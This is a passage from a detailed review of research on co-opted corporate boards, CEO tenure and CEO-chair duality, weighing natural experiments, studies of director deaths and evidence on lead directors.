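| About finance chiefs or how boards recruit | 3 | More tax avoidance under finance chiefs appointed by the CEO |
| Not about boards | 5 | Religion and politics, local elites in Sierra Leone |

Some of these placements are debatable. More volatile share prices, for example, could result from reckless management or from worthwhile risks. Hasan and Miah also contradict themselves about some studies. In their table, they report that analysts recommend companies with co-opted directors more favorably, but in their text they report the opposite, which matches Zaman and colleagues' account of the same study. In one place, Hasan and Miah write that a 2021 study by Harris and Erkan linked co-option to more earnings manipulation, and in another they write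 that it linked co-option to less.

The 14 findings of harm are also less independent than they look. Seventy percent of the articles in the review study American companies, and the underlying co-option data are free to download, so researchers have often tested the same measure on largely the same companies. If they test enough outcomes, some will appear linked to co-option by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those results than ones that show no link. Only 17 of the 30 articles tried to address the possibility that co-option was not the cause.

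The review also leaves out some of the most relevant work, including the study of investment cycles by Pan and colleagues and the fraud study by Khanna and colleagues. Hasan and Miah searched for terms such as "co-option" and "co-opted", but both studies use other names for the same measure.

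## Does co-option cause the weaker monitoring?

Boards with more co-opted directors pay their CEOs more and link dismissal less closely to share returns, but co-option may not be the reason. Long-serving CEOs tend to have highly co-opted boards and may be powerful for other reasons. New directors may be too inexperienced to challenge anyone. A CEO with an excellent record may earn lighter monitoring and also stay long enough for most of the board to change. Some companies may be unusual in ways that lead to both co-option and generous pay.

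Coles and colleagues tested directly whether long tenure or inexperience explained the weaker monitoring. To account for other, hidden causes, they used the 2002 stock exchange rules as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some companies more than others.

### Long-serving CEOs

To check whether long tenure explains their results, Coles and colleagues used residual co-option in place of co-option, and they also used years in office alone.

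The test with residual co-option adds almost nothing for pay, investment and pay-performance sensitivity. Residual co-option is co-option minus a constant and a fixed amount for each year in office. These regressions also adjust for years in office, so the coefficients on co-option and residual co-option must be nearly identical, whatever the real cause.

The test that uses years in office instead of co-option is more informative. Long tenure did not explain the higher pay or investment, and longer-serving CEOs had more of their wealth tied to the share price, not less. But long tenure could still explain the firing result, which also appeared in this test. None of the published regressions lets both tenure and co-option change how firing responds to returns.

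The coefficients also imply that co-option rises by about 0.03 for each year a CEO stays. In the pay regression, that rise goes with about 0.7% more pay, but the extra year itself goes with about 0.8% less. So after adjusting for the company's size and results, a typical CEO's pay doesn't grow as the board fills with co-opted directors. Pay is higher for CEOs whose boards have changed faster than usual for their time in office.

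Boards can change quickly for reasons unrelated to loyalty. A merger, for example, may bring in several directors at once and also give the CEO a bigger and harder job. The regressions adjust for sales but not for mergers. Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't solve this problem, because a merger changes the company.

### Inexperienced directors

A new director might be slow to react to bad results, or too ready to accept a proposed pay package, because of inexperience rather than sympathy for the CEO. Coles and colleagues used the board's average length of service as a measure of experience. Their results were similar when they adjusted for it, and when they used only the part of co-option that it didn't predict. On its own, average service had no effect on investment, pay-performance sensitivity or how firing responded to returns, but boards with longer-serving directors paid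 their CEOs less.

Tenure-weighted co-option, which gives more weight to co-opted directors who have served longer, can also help test whether inexperience explains the leniency. If it does, co-opted directors should get stricter as they learn about the company, and the weighted measure should predict leniency less well than simple co-option. The weighted measure did at least as well for firing (2.304 against 2.021) but worse for pay. Inexperience therefore probably doesn't explain the firing result, but it may account for some of the extra pay.

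### What a joining date can't show

If co-opted directors are lenient with a CEO because the CEO helped choose them, boards should also be more lenient with CEOs who have a formal role in choosing directors. Coles and colleagues tested this with Shivdasani and Yermack's older measure of CEO involvement. CEOs who were involved in choosing directors invested more, but they did not differ from other CEOs in pay, pay-performance sensitivity or the link between returns and firing.

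Coles and colleagues conclude that co-option captures something the older measure misses. That may be right, since a CEO can influence appointments informally. But the result fits poorly with the view that co-opted directors are lenient because the CEO picked them.

Many co-opted directors were probably not the CEO's pick, since companies that disclosed who had recommended a new director usually named someone else. If a quarter of co-opted directors accounted for the whole effect on pay, each of them would have four times the average effect found in the regressions.

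The measure can also miss a CEO's influence, because it treats directors appointed before the CEO's promotion as independent of the CEO, even if the CEO helped choose them in an earlier executive role. Random mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Other mistakes are not random, such as counting directors as co-opted when an activist investor brought them in to remove the CEO.

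### The natural experiment

Companies may also choose friendly boards because such boards suit them. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary results, which they did not publish in detail. In these results, co-option was higher at companies where a CEO's company-specific skills probably matter most, such as those that do a lot of research. At these companies, market value relative to assets also rose with co-option. If companies pick the level of co-option that suits them, comparing those with high and low levels won't show the effect of co-option.

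An outside event that changed co-option at some companies would get around this problem. The 2002 rules came close:

1. Some companies already had the required majority of independent directors in 2001, and others did not. Coles and colleagues call the two groups compliant and noncompliant.
2. Noncompliant companies generally appointed new independent directors, which raised co-option at a time that had nothing to do with the CEO's record.
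3. The rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law that Congress passed in the same year, also changed much else, including committees, accounting controls and press scrutiny. Compliant companies went through those changes too, so they can show how much the reforms altered the link between co-option and pay.

Coles and colleagues put this into a single regression, shown here for the logarithm of pay:

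*Pay = b₀ + b₁ × co-option + b₂ × after × co-option + b₃ × noncompliant × co-option + b₄ × after × noncompliant × co-option + other terms*

"After" is 1 from 2002 onward and 0 before. "Noncompliant" is 1 for companies without a majority of independent directors in 2001 and 0 for the rest. Each of the four combinations has its own slope, which is the change in log pay as co-option goes from 0 to 1. Coles and colleagues assume that every slope contains the true effect of co-option, which they call the "clean" effect. Most slopes also contain bias from hidden causes, and those from 2002 onward contain the effect of the reforms. The numbers in the last column of the table are invented.

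| Companies | Slope | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, before | b₁ | Clean effect + bias at compliant companies | 0.30 |
| Compliant, after | b₁ + b₂ | Clean effect + bias at compliant companies + reforms | 0.35 |
| Noncompliant, before | b₁ + b₃ | Clean effect + bias at noncompliant companies | 0.35 |
| Noncompliant, after | b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ | Clean effect + reforms | 0.25 |

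The bottom row has no bias because the exchanges, rather than the CEO or the board, caused the rise in co-option. It still includes the effect of the reforms. The two compliant rows differ only by that effect, which is b₂, or 0.05 in the example. Subtracting it from the bottom row leaves the clean effect:

*(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄) − b₂ = b₁ + b₃ + b₄*

In the example, that is 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.20.

In the example, the last coefficient, b₄, is −0.15, which is the bias at noncompliant companies with its sign reversed. Researchers who compare two groups before and after an event usually look at this coefficient, but here it would mislead them.

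### What the experiment found

The table compares the clean estimates with those from the main regressions. Each number in parentheses is the estimate divided by its standard error. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if this ratio is about 2 or higher, or about -2 or lower.

| Effect of co-option on | Main regression | Clean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Response of forced exits to returns | 2.00 (3.4) | 8.92 (1.7) |
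| Log of pay | 0.23 (4.0) | 0.84 (3.3) |
| Change in CEO wealth per 1% move in share price | −$285,000 (−1.6) | +$836,000 (1.2) |
| Capital expenditure as a share of assets | 0.006 (2.5) | 0.010 (1.0) |

Only the pay estimate is clearly different from zero. The firing estimate is significant at the 10% level, and the other two are not significant.

The pay estimate is also surprisingly large. A coefficient of 0.84 means pay rises by about 130% as a board goes from no co-option to full co-option (*e*^0.84 = 2.32), compared with 25% in the main regression. One more co-opted director on a board of ten would be associated with almost 9% higher pay. The 95% confidence interval for the full change is wide, from roughly 40% to 280%.

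If the 0.84 estimate is right, unmeasured factors must be masking nearly three-quarters of the effect in the main regression. That would mean CEOs with highly co-opted boards would otherwise earn far less than average. The earned-trust explanation predicts the opposite, because an able CEO should get both a friendlier board and higher pay. Errors in measuring co-option could hide part of the effect, but a flaw in the experiment seems at least as likely.

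The firing estimate is even harder to take literally. If the response to returns at zero co-option is about −2.15, as in the main regression, a coefficient of 8.92 would mean that the response disappears once 24% of the board is co-opted. On boards with more co-option than that, which include most of those in the sample, good returns would make a forced exit more likely. The estimate is so imprecise that it is also compatible with the 2.00 in the main regression, or with no effect.

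The estimate for CEO wealth weakens the argument that the extra pay doesn't compensate for risk. In the experiment the estimate changes sign and, at $836,000, is larger than the sample average of $789,000. The estimate isn't statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that these CEOs took on more risk along with their higher pay.

### Weak points in the experiment

#### Independence rose too

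For example, a board of ten might have four independent directors and four co-opted ones. To get an independent majority without removing anyone, it must add three independent directors. Independence and co-option then both rise from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 13. The regressions adjust for independence, but a clean comparison would need the rules to have raised co-option at some of these companies and independence at others, which they did not do.

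Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, used the same rules to study board independence and found that monitoring became stricter. They matched noncompliant companies with similar compliant ones in the same industry and compared how sensitive forced CEO exits were to performance before and after the change. That sensitivity increased significantly at companies that had to make their boards more independent.

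This seriously challenges Coles and colleagues, who found that board independence had no effect on how CEO firings responded to company returns and that co-option weakened the response. If both findings were right, noncompliant companies should have become more lenient, because their new directors were co-opted. The two studies are compatible only if something else in the reforms outweighed the effect of co-option.

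One possible cause is the CEO's influence over the nominating committee. Guo and Masulis found that CEO firing also became more sensitive to performance at companies that already had an independent majority but had to make their nominating committee fully independent. The effect was stronger where the CEO had been a member of the committee. Making the audit or compensation committee independent had no significant effect. These results suggest that who controls a director's seat matters, which fits the self-interest explanation. A director who joins under a CEO with no formal say over renomination may have less reason to be lenient.

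#### The reforms may not have affected everyone equally

The calculation estimates the effect of the reforms at compliant companies and subtracts it from the slope at noncompliant ones. That works only if the reforms changed the link between pay and co-option by the same amount in both groups. But noncompliant companies had more to change, and investors may have watched them more closely.

*How Sarbanes-Oxley Affects Board Changes and CEO Turnover* (2017) notes that the compliant companies, which had an independent majority, may also have added independent directors under pressure from investors after the scandals. That would weaken the comparison, because part of the compliant group would have gone through a milder version of the same change.

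#### Most later changes were not forced

The assumption that bias disappears at noncompliant companies after 2002 is probably the weakest. The rules forced one round of appointments, but the data run to 2010. By then many of the CEOs from 2002 had left, which reset co-option to 0, and it built up again under their successors. A CEO who took over in 2005 and did well could earn both trust and a co-opted board, just as before the reforms. The regression uses all the variation in co-option, not just the part caused by the exchanges' rules.

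### One measure, many outcomes

Coles and colleagues ended their paper by inviting other researchers to test whether co-option is related to takeover bids, takeover defenses, debt, cash, hedging, dividends and much else. Many did, and some of their results are probably due to chance.

If co-option had no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, and researchers tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, the number of articles in Hasan and Miah's review, an estimate would need to be about 3.1 times its standard error to be significant, instead of about 2.

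The original results for firing (3.4) and pay (3.9) pass that test, as does the clean estimate for pay (3.3), but investment (2.5) does not. The correction is harsh on Coles and colleagues because they stated their four predictions before anyone tried the other outcomes, but it shows which of their findings are least likely to be due to chance. It guards only against chance, and a hidden cause can also produce a very high ratio.

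Each study that reuses the 2002 rules for a new outcome also relies on the assumption that the effect of co-option can be separated from the reforms' other effects. That assumption becomes less plausible as researchers find more outcomes that changed after 2002.

### Ninety years of boards

The 1996–2010 sample is too short to follow many companies through several CEOs. For *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2019), Graham, Kim and Leary built a much longer record, largely by copying directors' names from old investment manuals. It covers companies listed on two New York exchanges between 1918 and 2011, with 87,734 company-years, more than 16,000 CEOs and over 10,000 CEO changes. The published version (2020) starts in 1920.

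Graham and colleagues studied independence, not co-option. They counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the CEO's last name. The old manuals don't list business ties, so some of these directors would count as gray in modern data.

About 35% of the board changed in the year a new CEO took over, but the new directors were much like the old ones. When an insider became CEO, an average of 0.99 independent directors joined and 0.96 left, while 2.46 other directors joined and 2.60 left. The other directors usually include the new CEO among those joining and the old CEO among those leaving.

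After that, independence fell by only 0.14 percentage points for each year the CEO stayed. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. A company's past board independence predicted its current independence far better than the CEO's tenure did. Of the companies in the least independent quarter, 58.5% were still in that quarter ten years later.

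The study also shows that comparisons between companies can be misleading. When Graham and colleagues compared different companies from 1996 to 2011, board independence was 0.32 points lower for each year of CEO tenure. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was 0.02 points and no longer significant. Long-serving CEOs tended to work at companies whose boards were less independent anyway, which is the "unusual companies" explanation.

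#### Why co-option can still rise

A fall in independence of only 0.14 points a year can hide larger changes to the board, because replacing one independent director with another can raise co-option without changing independence. Over the first six full years under a CEO promoted from inside, the yearly averages add up to 5.2 independent directors joining and 4.7 leaving, so the number of independent directors barely changed. Some seats may have changed hands more than once.

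All of those 5.2 newcomers were co-opted, so co-option can rise by about 3 percentage points a year, as the estimates of Coles and colleagues imply, while independence falls by a small fraction of a point. Graham and colleagues therefore provide no evidence against a large rise in co-option, but they do show that CEOs rarely got friendlier boards by replacing independent directors with insiders.

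After 2002 even the small fall in independence disappeared, but CEOs became more likely to become chair. The probability that a CEO was also chair rose by about 2.2 percentage points for each year in office before 2002, and by about half a point more per year afterward. Graham and colleagues suggest that when rules stop a CEO from weakening the board in one way, the CEO may bargain for another.

Pressure from shareholders could also stop the decline in board independence. In an account of an earlier version of *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, Graham reports that longer CEO tenure was no longer associated with lower independence after activist hedge funds had targeted a company.

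#### Did good results come first?

The bargaining model predicts that good results come before a decline in board independence, and they did. Independence fell over time under CEOs whose companies had above-median profitability for their industry in the first three years, but not under other CEOs. When Graham and colleagues followed individual CEOs, independence also fell more after three years of strong results.

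The board seems to have responded to the CEO's own performance and not to luck, since there was no significant decline when the whole industry did well. This supports the idea that CEOs earn their boards' trust over the idea that they weaken their boards whenever they can. But the changes were small, and nobody has shown with these data that co-option also rises faster after good results.

CEOs hired from outside don't fit the model. Untested outsiders should have little power to bargain for a friendlier board, but board independence fell by 2.8 points in the year they arrived and then mostly recovered over the next six years. Graham and colleagues suggest that these CEOs needed insiders on the board for advice about a company they didn't know.

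#### When powerful CEOs die

Graham and colleagues studied share prices around as many as 336 deaths and serious illnesses of CEOs between 1950 and 2011. Over five days, returns were about 3 percentage points higher when the CEO had been powerful, whether they defined that as having served more than 11 years, also being the chair, or having founded the company. We would expect the opposite if powerful CEOs had simply earned the board's trust, because shareholders should then lose when such a CEO dies.

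The contrast was clear for sudden deaths, which investors could not have expected. Shares fell by 1.3% relative to the market when a shorter-serving CEO died and rose by about 1.8% when a long-serving one did. But for CEOs who were also chair, the difference after sudden deaths was smaller and not significant.

This is some of the best evidence that long-serving CEOs can stay in the job after they stop being useful, which earned trust alone doesn't explain. But Graham and colleagues point out that it could also fit a fair bargain in which a company promised a successful CEO generous future rewards, which shareholders get back if the CEO dies. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of co-option, because a death removes the CEO and resets co-option at the same moment, and the share price reflects both.

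### When directors die

The sudden death of a director is a cleaner test because the CEO stays. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied such deaths in the United States between 1994 and 2007. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), they found 229 deaths, 108 of them among independent directors. Share prices fell 0.85% on average after an independent director died, or about $35 million in market value at a typical company in the study.

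Returns were 1.8 percentage points higher if the director had joined under the current CEO than if the director had joined earlier. An earlier draft, *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), found a fall of 1.48% for independent directors who had joined before the CEO and no effect for those who had joined after.

These deaths come close to an experiment on co-option itself. Once the board fills the seat, co-option is higher than before the death if the dead director predated the CEO, and otherwise unchanged. If the two groups of directors were equally able, the difference between investors' reactions to their deaths is the value investors put on the increase in co-option.

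Experience doesn't seem to explain the gap. Directors who predate the CEO have usually served longer, but investors' reaction to a director's death was 0.16 points less negative for each year the director had served. The CEO's time in office is harder to rule out as an explanation. When a director who predates the CEO dies, it is more likely to be early in the CEO's term, when the CEO is less proven and the board's judgment matters more.

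Differences in ability are another concern. The study of independence addressed this by using directors who sat on several boards, so that one death affected more than one company. *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a blog post about the study, describes a comparison of 30 directors who were independent at some companies and insiders at others. Companies where the director had been independent lost about 5% more, even though the person's talent was the same at both. A similar comparison of directors who predated the CEO at one company and were co-opted at another would be very useful, but few deaths would qualify.

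Studies of other director deaths show why ability and experience matter. In *Powerful Independent Directors*, Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014) found that company value fell significantly only when the independent director had been well connected in business networks. *Zombie Board* examined how a death changed the board's average length of service. Shares rose if the death moved that average toward the level that seemed best for company value, and fell if it moved the average away. The first study measures the value of a director's connections, and the second measures the value of a board that is experienced but has not served too long. Either could overlap with co-option.

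Share prices also can't show whether investors thought they had lost a stricter monitor or just a better adviser, and a director who predates the CEO may be either. Following CEO pay and dismissals for several years after these deaths would help distinguish the two.

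## What happens when the CEO also chairs the board?

A CEO who becomes chair of the board can gain power over it without changing its membership. Researchers call holding both posts CEO duality. Some older papers use "dual leadership" for the opposite, when two people hold the posts.

A CEO who chairs the board influences what directors discuss, what they read beforehand and when they meet, while co-option concerns who the directors are. A CEO can have either kind of power without the other. A new CEO who becomes chair on the first day has a board with a co-option of 0, and a CEO with a fully co-opted board may have an outsider as chair. The board can remove the CEO as chair at its next meeting, but co-option rarely falls while the same CEO stays.

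CEOs tend to become chair as more of the board is appointed under them. Only 3 of the 65 new CEOs at S&P 500 companies in 2025 became chair at the same time, according to *CEO/Chair Leadership*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board (Marchis-Mouren, 2026). Graham and colleagues found that CEOs also become more likely to hold the chair with each year in office. By the time most CEOs become chair, some of the directors have already changed.

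### What a chair controls

The economist Michael Jensen, who wanted companies to separate the posts of CEO and chair, said in a 1993 speech that the chair's job was to run board meetings and oversee how the board hires, fires, evaluates and pays the CEO (quoted in Brickley, Coles and Jarrell, 1997, *Leadership structure*). Jensen thought an independent chair should at least have the right to initiate board appointments and committee assignments, and to set the agenda jointly with the CEO. The right to initiate board appointments involves influence over who joins the board, but the other rights concern how the board works.

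Much of a chair's power is over timing and information. Suppose a company reports a large loss in March and its next regular board meeting is in June. An independent chair can call the directors together within days. A CEO who is also chair has an incentive to wait until June, and can then open the meeting with management's explanation of the loss. The other directors have to wait too, unless the bylaws let them call a meeting.

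A CEO may also be reluctant to give the board precise information because it makes close monitoring easier, a point that *Do Lead Directors Enhance Monitoring by the Board?* (Chen and Ma, 2017) draws from economic models of boards. An independent chair can ask for the missing figures before the meeting. During the meeting, the chair can encourage or discourage disagreement. The business school IESE considers a chair's ability to draw out dissent, along with norms that make it safe to challenge the CEO, more important than the directors' qualifications on paper.

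### Lead independent directors

Many companies whose CEO is also chair appoint a lead independent director as a counterweight. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Sharing the lead* (2017) describes the role as a compromise in which the CEO and the board share power. The role is fairly new. In Chen and Ma's S&P 1500 data, only eight companies with a combined CEO and chair had a lead director in 2002. By 2013, about 70% of S&P 500 companies had one.

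The title reveals little about the job. The NYSE requires companies to have an independent director preside when the outside directors meet without management. In 2004 the "lead director" of Beam had no duty beyond this, while in 2011 the "presiding director" of Caterpillar also set agendas and reviewed the information going to the board. Chen and Ma therefore counted someone as a lead director only if the company had assigned at least one further duty. They sorted 27,789 such assignments into six groups:

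| Type of duty | Share of lead directors with at least one |
|---|---|
| Agendas and meetings | 82% |
| Flow of information | 73% |
| Sole contact for shareholders | 18% |
| Oversight of the board | 18% |
| Oversight of management | 15% |
| Hiring outside advisers | 10% |

A lead director with the right duties can do much of what an independent chair does, such as calling meetings or asking for better papers. But the CEO still presides over the full board, and a duty to give "input" on the agenda is weaker than a right to decide it. At a 2008 conference that Chen and Ma cite, one non-executive chair rated independent chairs 10 out of 10 and lead directors about 4.

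Having a lead director could even make a board easier to influence, because the CEO may need to win over only one person. The job description doesn't require the lead director to have joined before the CEO, but lead directors tend to have served longer than other directors, which makes it more likely that they did.

#### Do they make a difference?

Chen and Ma matched companies that appointed a lead director with similar ones that did not. When a company's share return relative to its industry fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the chance of a forced CEO exit was an estimated 1.3 percentage points higher with a lead director. That is a large difference, since forced exits occurred in only 3.3% of company-years.

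Companies choose whether to appoint a lead director, so Chen and Ma also used two outside events. In 2004 the voting adviser ISS said it would keep supporting shareholder proposals for an independent chair unless the company had a lead director with clearly defined duties. In 2010 the SEC began requiring companies with a combined CEO and chair to disclose whether they had a lead director, and why. Both changes put pressure mainly on companies that combined the posts. After each change, CEO firing at those companies became more sensitive to poor returns than at companies with separate posts.

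Duties involving meetings, agendas and information had a significant effect after both events, but overseeing management did not. This is the most direct evidence that a chair's procedural powers matter. However, ISS and the SEC changed other policies at about the same time. The ISS change also came soon after the exchanges' new board rules, which may have affected companies with powerful CEOs more than others. Chen and Ma also counted any departure at 55 or younger as forced, so some of the departures they counted as forced were voluntary.

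*Lead Independent Directors* (2019), a study of American companies from 1999 to 2015, found that investors reacted positively when a company created the role of lead independent director.

### The case for separate posts

Brickley and colleagues summarize the classic argument, which Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen made in 1983. A large company has to propose a decision, approve it, carry it out and check the results. Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and checking "decision control". They argue that when the people who run a company don't own it, shareholders are safer if different people do the two jobs.

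The CEO heads decision management and the board is the top of decision control, so a CEO who chairs the board leads both. An official at the Institute of Directors in London described such a person as "marking his own exam papers."

Fama and Jensen partly concede that their argument counts against combining the posts of CEO and chair, but think effective outside directors can limit the danger. Brickley and colleagues add that even a CEO who chairs the board doesn't approve decisions alone. The other directors still vote, and committees handle pay and auditing. In the early 1990s, boards removed the CEO-chairs of General Motors, IBM, American Express, Kodak and Westinghouse, although critics thought more independent boards would have acted sooner.

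### The case for combining them

*Leadership structure* argued that reformers had counted the benefits of separating the posts of CEO and chair but ignored the drawbacks. Jeffrey Coles, who wrote it with two other economists, later helped develop the measure of co-option.

Someone also has to monitor an independent chair, who can use power over the agenda and the CEO's job for personal benefit and usually has less money and reputation at stake in the company than the CEO does. The chair has to learn what the CEO already knows, and some of that knowledge is lost in the transfer. With two leaders, outsiders may not know who is in charge or whom to blame. The chair's pay is a smaller concern; General Motors paid its outside chair $300,000 in 1993.

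The most original part of the argument is that a rule requiring separate posts would stop boards from rewarding a successful new CEO with the position of chair. In a process called "passing the baton", the old CEO hands over the job but stays on as chair while the board watches the successor. If the successor does well, he or she also becomes chair and the old CEO leaves. American Express used a stricter version in 1993. After removing its CEO-chair, the board made an outside director chair and set up a committee to monitor the new CEO, Harvey Golub. Five months later, it promoted Golub to chair and dissolved the committee.

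In Brickley and colleagues' sample of 661 large American companies, the CEO was also chair at 81% at the end of 1988, and someone else was chair at 14%. Most of these separate chairs were former CEOs, founders or other past or present executives. Only 17 companies, or 2.6%, had a chair who had never worked for them.

They then followed 50 CEOs who had been in office for less than three years and were not yet chair. Within five years, 24 had become chair and seven had left both the job and the board. The median share return was 5.4% a year for those promoted, measured up to their promotion, and −28.4% for those who left. Only five were still CEO but not chair, all at companies where the chair was a founder or long-serving executive who owned a lot of shares.

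These numbers support the idea that boards use the chair as a reward for good results. They also fit Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, in which successful CEOs use their strong position to get weaker monitoring. A board that gives its CEO the chair after three good years may find it harder to act if results later worsen.

Brickley and colleagues also argued that combining the two posts was probably efficient because so many competing companies did it. Most large American companies have since separated the posts, so the same reasoning would now support separation.

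### Are CEOs who chair the board harder to fire?

Goyal and Park (2002) found that CEO turnover was significantly less sensitive to company performance when the CEO was also chair. They concluded that boards without an independent leader find it difficult to remove a CEO who performs poorly.

The regressions in *Co-opted Boards* support this only in part. Coles and colleagues controlled for CEO duality and got a coefficient of −1.148, about five times its standard error. CEOs who were also chair therefore had about a third of other CEOs' odds of a forced exit (*e*^−1.148 = 0.32). If a CEO who wasn't chair had a 2.5% chance of being forced out in a year, a similar CEO who was also chair would have a chance of about 0.8%.

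But having the CEO chair the board did not clearly change how firing responded to returns. The coefficient for this effect was 0.100, with a standard error of about 0.33, compared with 1.610 for co-option in the same regression. When Coles and colleagues used tenure-weighted co-option instead, the coefficient became −0.449, which would mean a slightly stronger response, but it was not significant either. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, and an average board's overall response was about −1.2, so the weaker response that Goyal and Park found is still possible.

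Much of the gap in the odds could arise without any weakness on the board's part. If boards make CEOs chair only after a successful trial period, those who fail the trial lose their jobs before they can become chair, and CEO-chairs are people the board has already decided to keep.

The other is the age rule, which counts a departure as forced only if the CEO is under 60. In Brickley and colleagues' 1988 data, the median age was 58.5 for CEOs who were also chair and 53.2 for those who were not. A typical CEO-chair would therefore reach 60 within two years, after which even a dismissal would count as voluntary.

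Lead directors became more common, and in the later years of the *Co-opted Boards* data many CEO-chairs had one. This may also have hidden some of the effect that combining the CEO and chair roles has on how CEO firings respond to returns.

#### Britain after 1992

Britain offers a test because many companies there separated the two posts within a few years. In December 1992, after several corporate scandals, the Cadbury Committee recommended that listed companies have at least three outside directors and different people as CEO and chair. In *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (2002), Dahya, McConnell and Travlos followed 460 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996.

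At the 288 companies that began following both recommendations during those years, forced CEO exits rose from 2.7% to 5.0% a year, mostly at companies with below-average profitability. At the 150 companies that had followed both all along, the rate fell from 3.8% to 3.1%, so a general change in attitudes to firing CEOs doesn't seem to explain the rise.

Dahya and colleagues then tested which recommendation mattered. The link between poor results and firing was stronger where outsiders made up more of the board, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Having one person as both CEO and chair made no measurable difference to the link in any of four versions of the test.

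This is evidence against a large effect of duality, but it isn't decisive. The researchers counted 160 companies that adopted both recommendations at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A rival study, *Executive turnover in UK firms*, also found that British managers lost their jobs more quickly after the Cadbury report, but it found no evidence that board changes were the reason.

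### Do companies perform better with separate posts?

Researchers have for decades compared the financial results of companies whose CEO chairs the board with those of companies that separate the two posts, and neither group has consistently done better. Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998), in *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance*, found little consistency in earlier results. Tellez (2026), in *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate*, cites a 2023 review of 314 studies that reached the same conclusion. Tellez's organization, the investment research group FCLTGlobal, found no significant difference between the two groups in ten-year returns on invested capital.

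*A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 139 studies, covering 45,889 companies, to estimate how boards' characteristics relate to financial performance on average. Some of the links were statistically significant, but all were too small to be meaningful.

Passing the baton makes it hard to interpret comparisons between companies that separate the posts of CEO and chair and companies that combine them. Many companies with separate posts are partway through a succession, and in two years their CEO may hold both. The comparison is then partly between new CEOs and established ones. The same problem affects Brickley and colleagues' own results. Companies with combined posts did better in seven of the eight regressions, and the difference was statistically significant in three,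 but the CEOs may have been made chair because their companies were already doing well.

#### When companies split the posts

Studies of companies that change their leadership structure avoid part of this problem. Brickley and colleagues found 102 companies that announced between 1984 and 1991 that they would separate the CEO and chair roles. On average, their share prices did not move significantly. In the 61 cases with no other company news at the time, prices fell by an average of 0.7%, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of three tests.

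Dey, Engel and Liu (2011), in *CEO and board chair roles*, studied companies that split the posts under pressure from investors. These companies' shares did worse when the split was announced, and the companies performed worse afterward, especially those whose characteristics suggested that a combined post would suit them. This supports the view that some companies have good reasons to combine the posts. But investors usually put pressure on companies they are worried about, and some of those would have done badly anyway.

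How a company splits the posts may matter too. *CEO and chair roles shouldn't be split unless completely necessary, study finds* (2012), a summary of research by Krause and Semadeni, lists their three types of split. In an apprentice split, the CEO-chair hands the CEO job to a successor and stays on as chair. In a departure split, the CEO-chair leaves and two new people take over. In a demotion split, the CEO-chair remains CEO but loses the chair to someone independent.

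Krause and Semadeni recommend splitting the posts only when a company has a performance problem, and then only by demotion, in which the CEO stays but someone else becomes chair. This fits the idea that a board has to show a failing CEO that things must change. However, unusually bad results tend to improve somewhat whatever a company does, and unusually good ones tend to slip back, so comparing splits after bad and good years could exaggerate the benefit after bad years and the harm after good ones. Demotions have also been rare. Of the 102 splits that Brickley and colleagues found, only five were demotions. In 76, the company kept the same chair and appointed a new CEO, and in 21 it appointed two new people.

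### Opposite effects behind a zero average

The choice can matter even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose half of companies are of one type and half are of another, and the return each type earns depends on its structure. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Combined posts | Separate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Company in a volatile market | 10% | 8% |
| Mature company with a lot of cash | 8% | 10% |

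If every board picks the structure that suits its company, all companies earn 10%, and researchers find no gap between those with combined posts and those with separate ones. A law requiring separate posts would then reduce the average return to 9%. If boards pick at random, both groups earn 9% on average, and researchers again find no gap. The law would then leave the average at 9%, because gains at mature companies would cancel out losses at volatile ones.

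There is some evidence that investors' views on combining the CEO and chair posts depend on the company. Goergen, a researcher who studied share price reactions, told Fortune (2023) that investors welcomed a combined post at companies facing volatile share prices or threats to their products. They preferred an independent chair at mature, complex companies with large market shares or large cash reserves. Closer monitoring should help most at companies with large cash reserves, because their CEOs have the most room to spend badly. *Firms' Rationales for CEO Duality* similarly found that investors judge a company's stated reasons for combining the posts in light of its characteristics.

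Jayaraman et al. (2021) quote a review by Krause and colleagues that opposes any general requirement to separate the posts of CEO and chair because the issue is "too important and too idiosyncratic" for one rule. That conclusion depends on boards choosing well. If CEOs become chair mainly because their boards are too weak to refuse, then without a general requirement the decision is largely the CEO's.

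### The position in 2026

Most large American companies now separate the roles of CEO and chair. Marchis-Mouren reports that in 2025 the CEO was also chair at 42% of S&P 500 companies, down from 47% in 2020, and that 39% had an independent chair, up from 33%. In the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies, 34% combined the roles and just over 46% had an independent chair.

Other counts differ by a few points, probably because their dates and definitions differ. The *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that 61% of S&P 500 boards have separate CEO and chair posts, up from 27% in 2004, and 42% have an independent chair. Tellez counts 46% with combined posts at the end of 2025.

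The remaining companies, just under a fifth of the S&P 500 in Marchis-Mouren's figures, have a chair who is neither the CEO nor independent. In a Spencer Stuart survey of public company boards, such a chair was most often the former CEO (47%) or the founder (14%). When a former CEO stays on as chair, measured co-option falls to 0, but the new CEO works under someone who may have helped choose many of the directors and whose decisions the new CEO may need to reverse.

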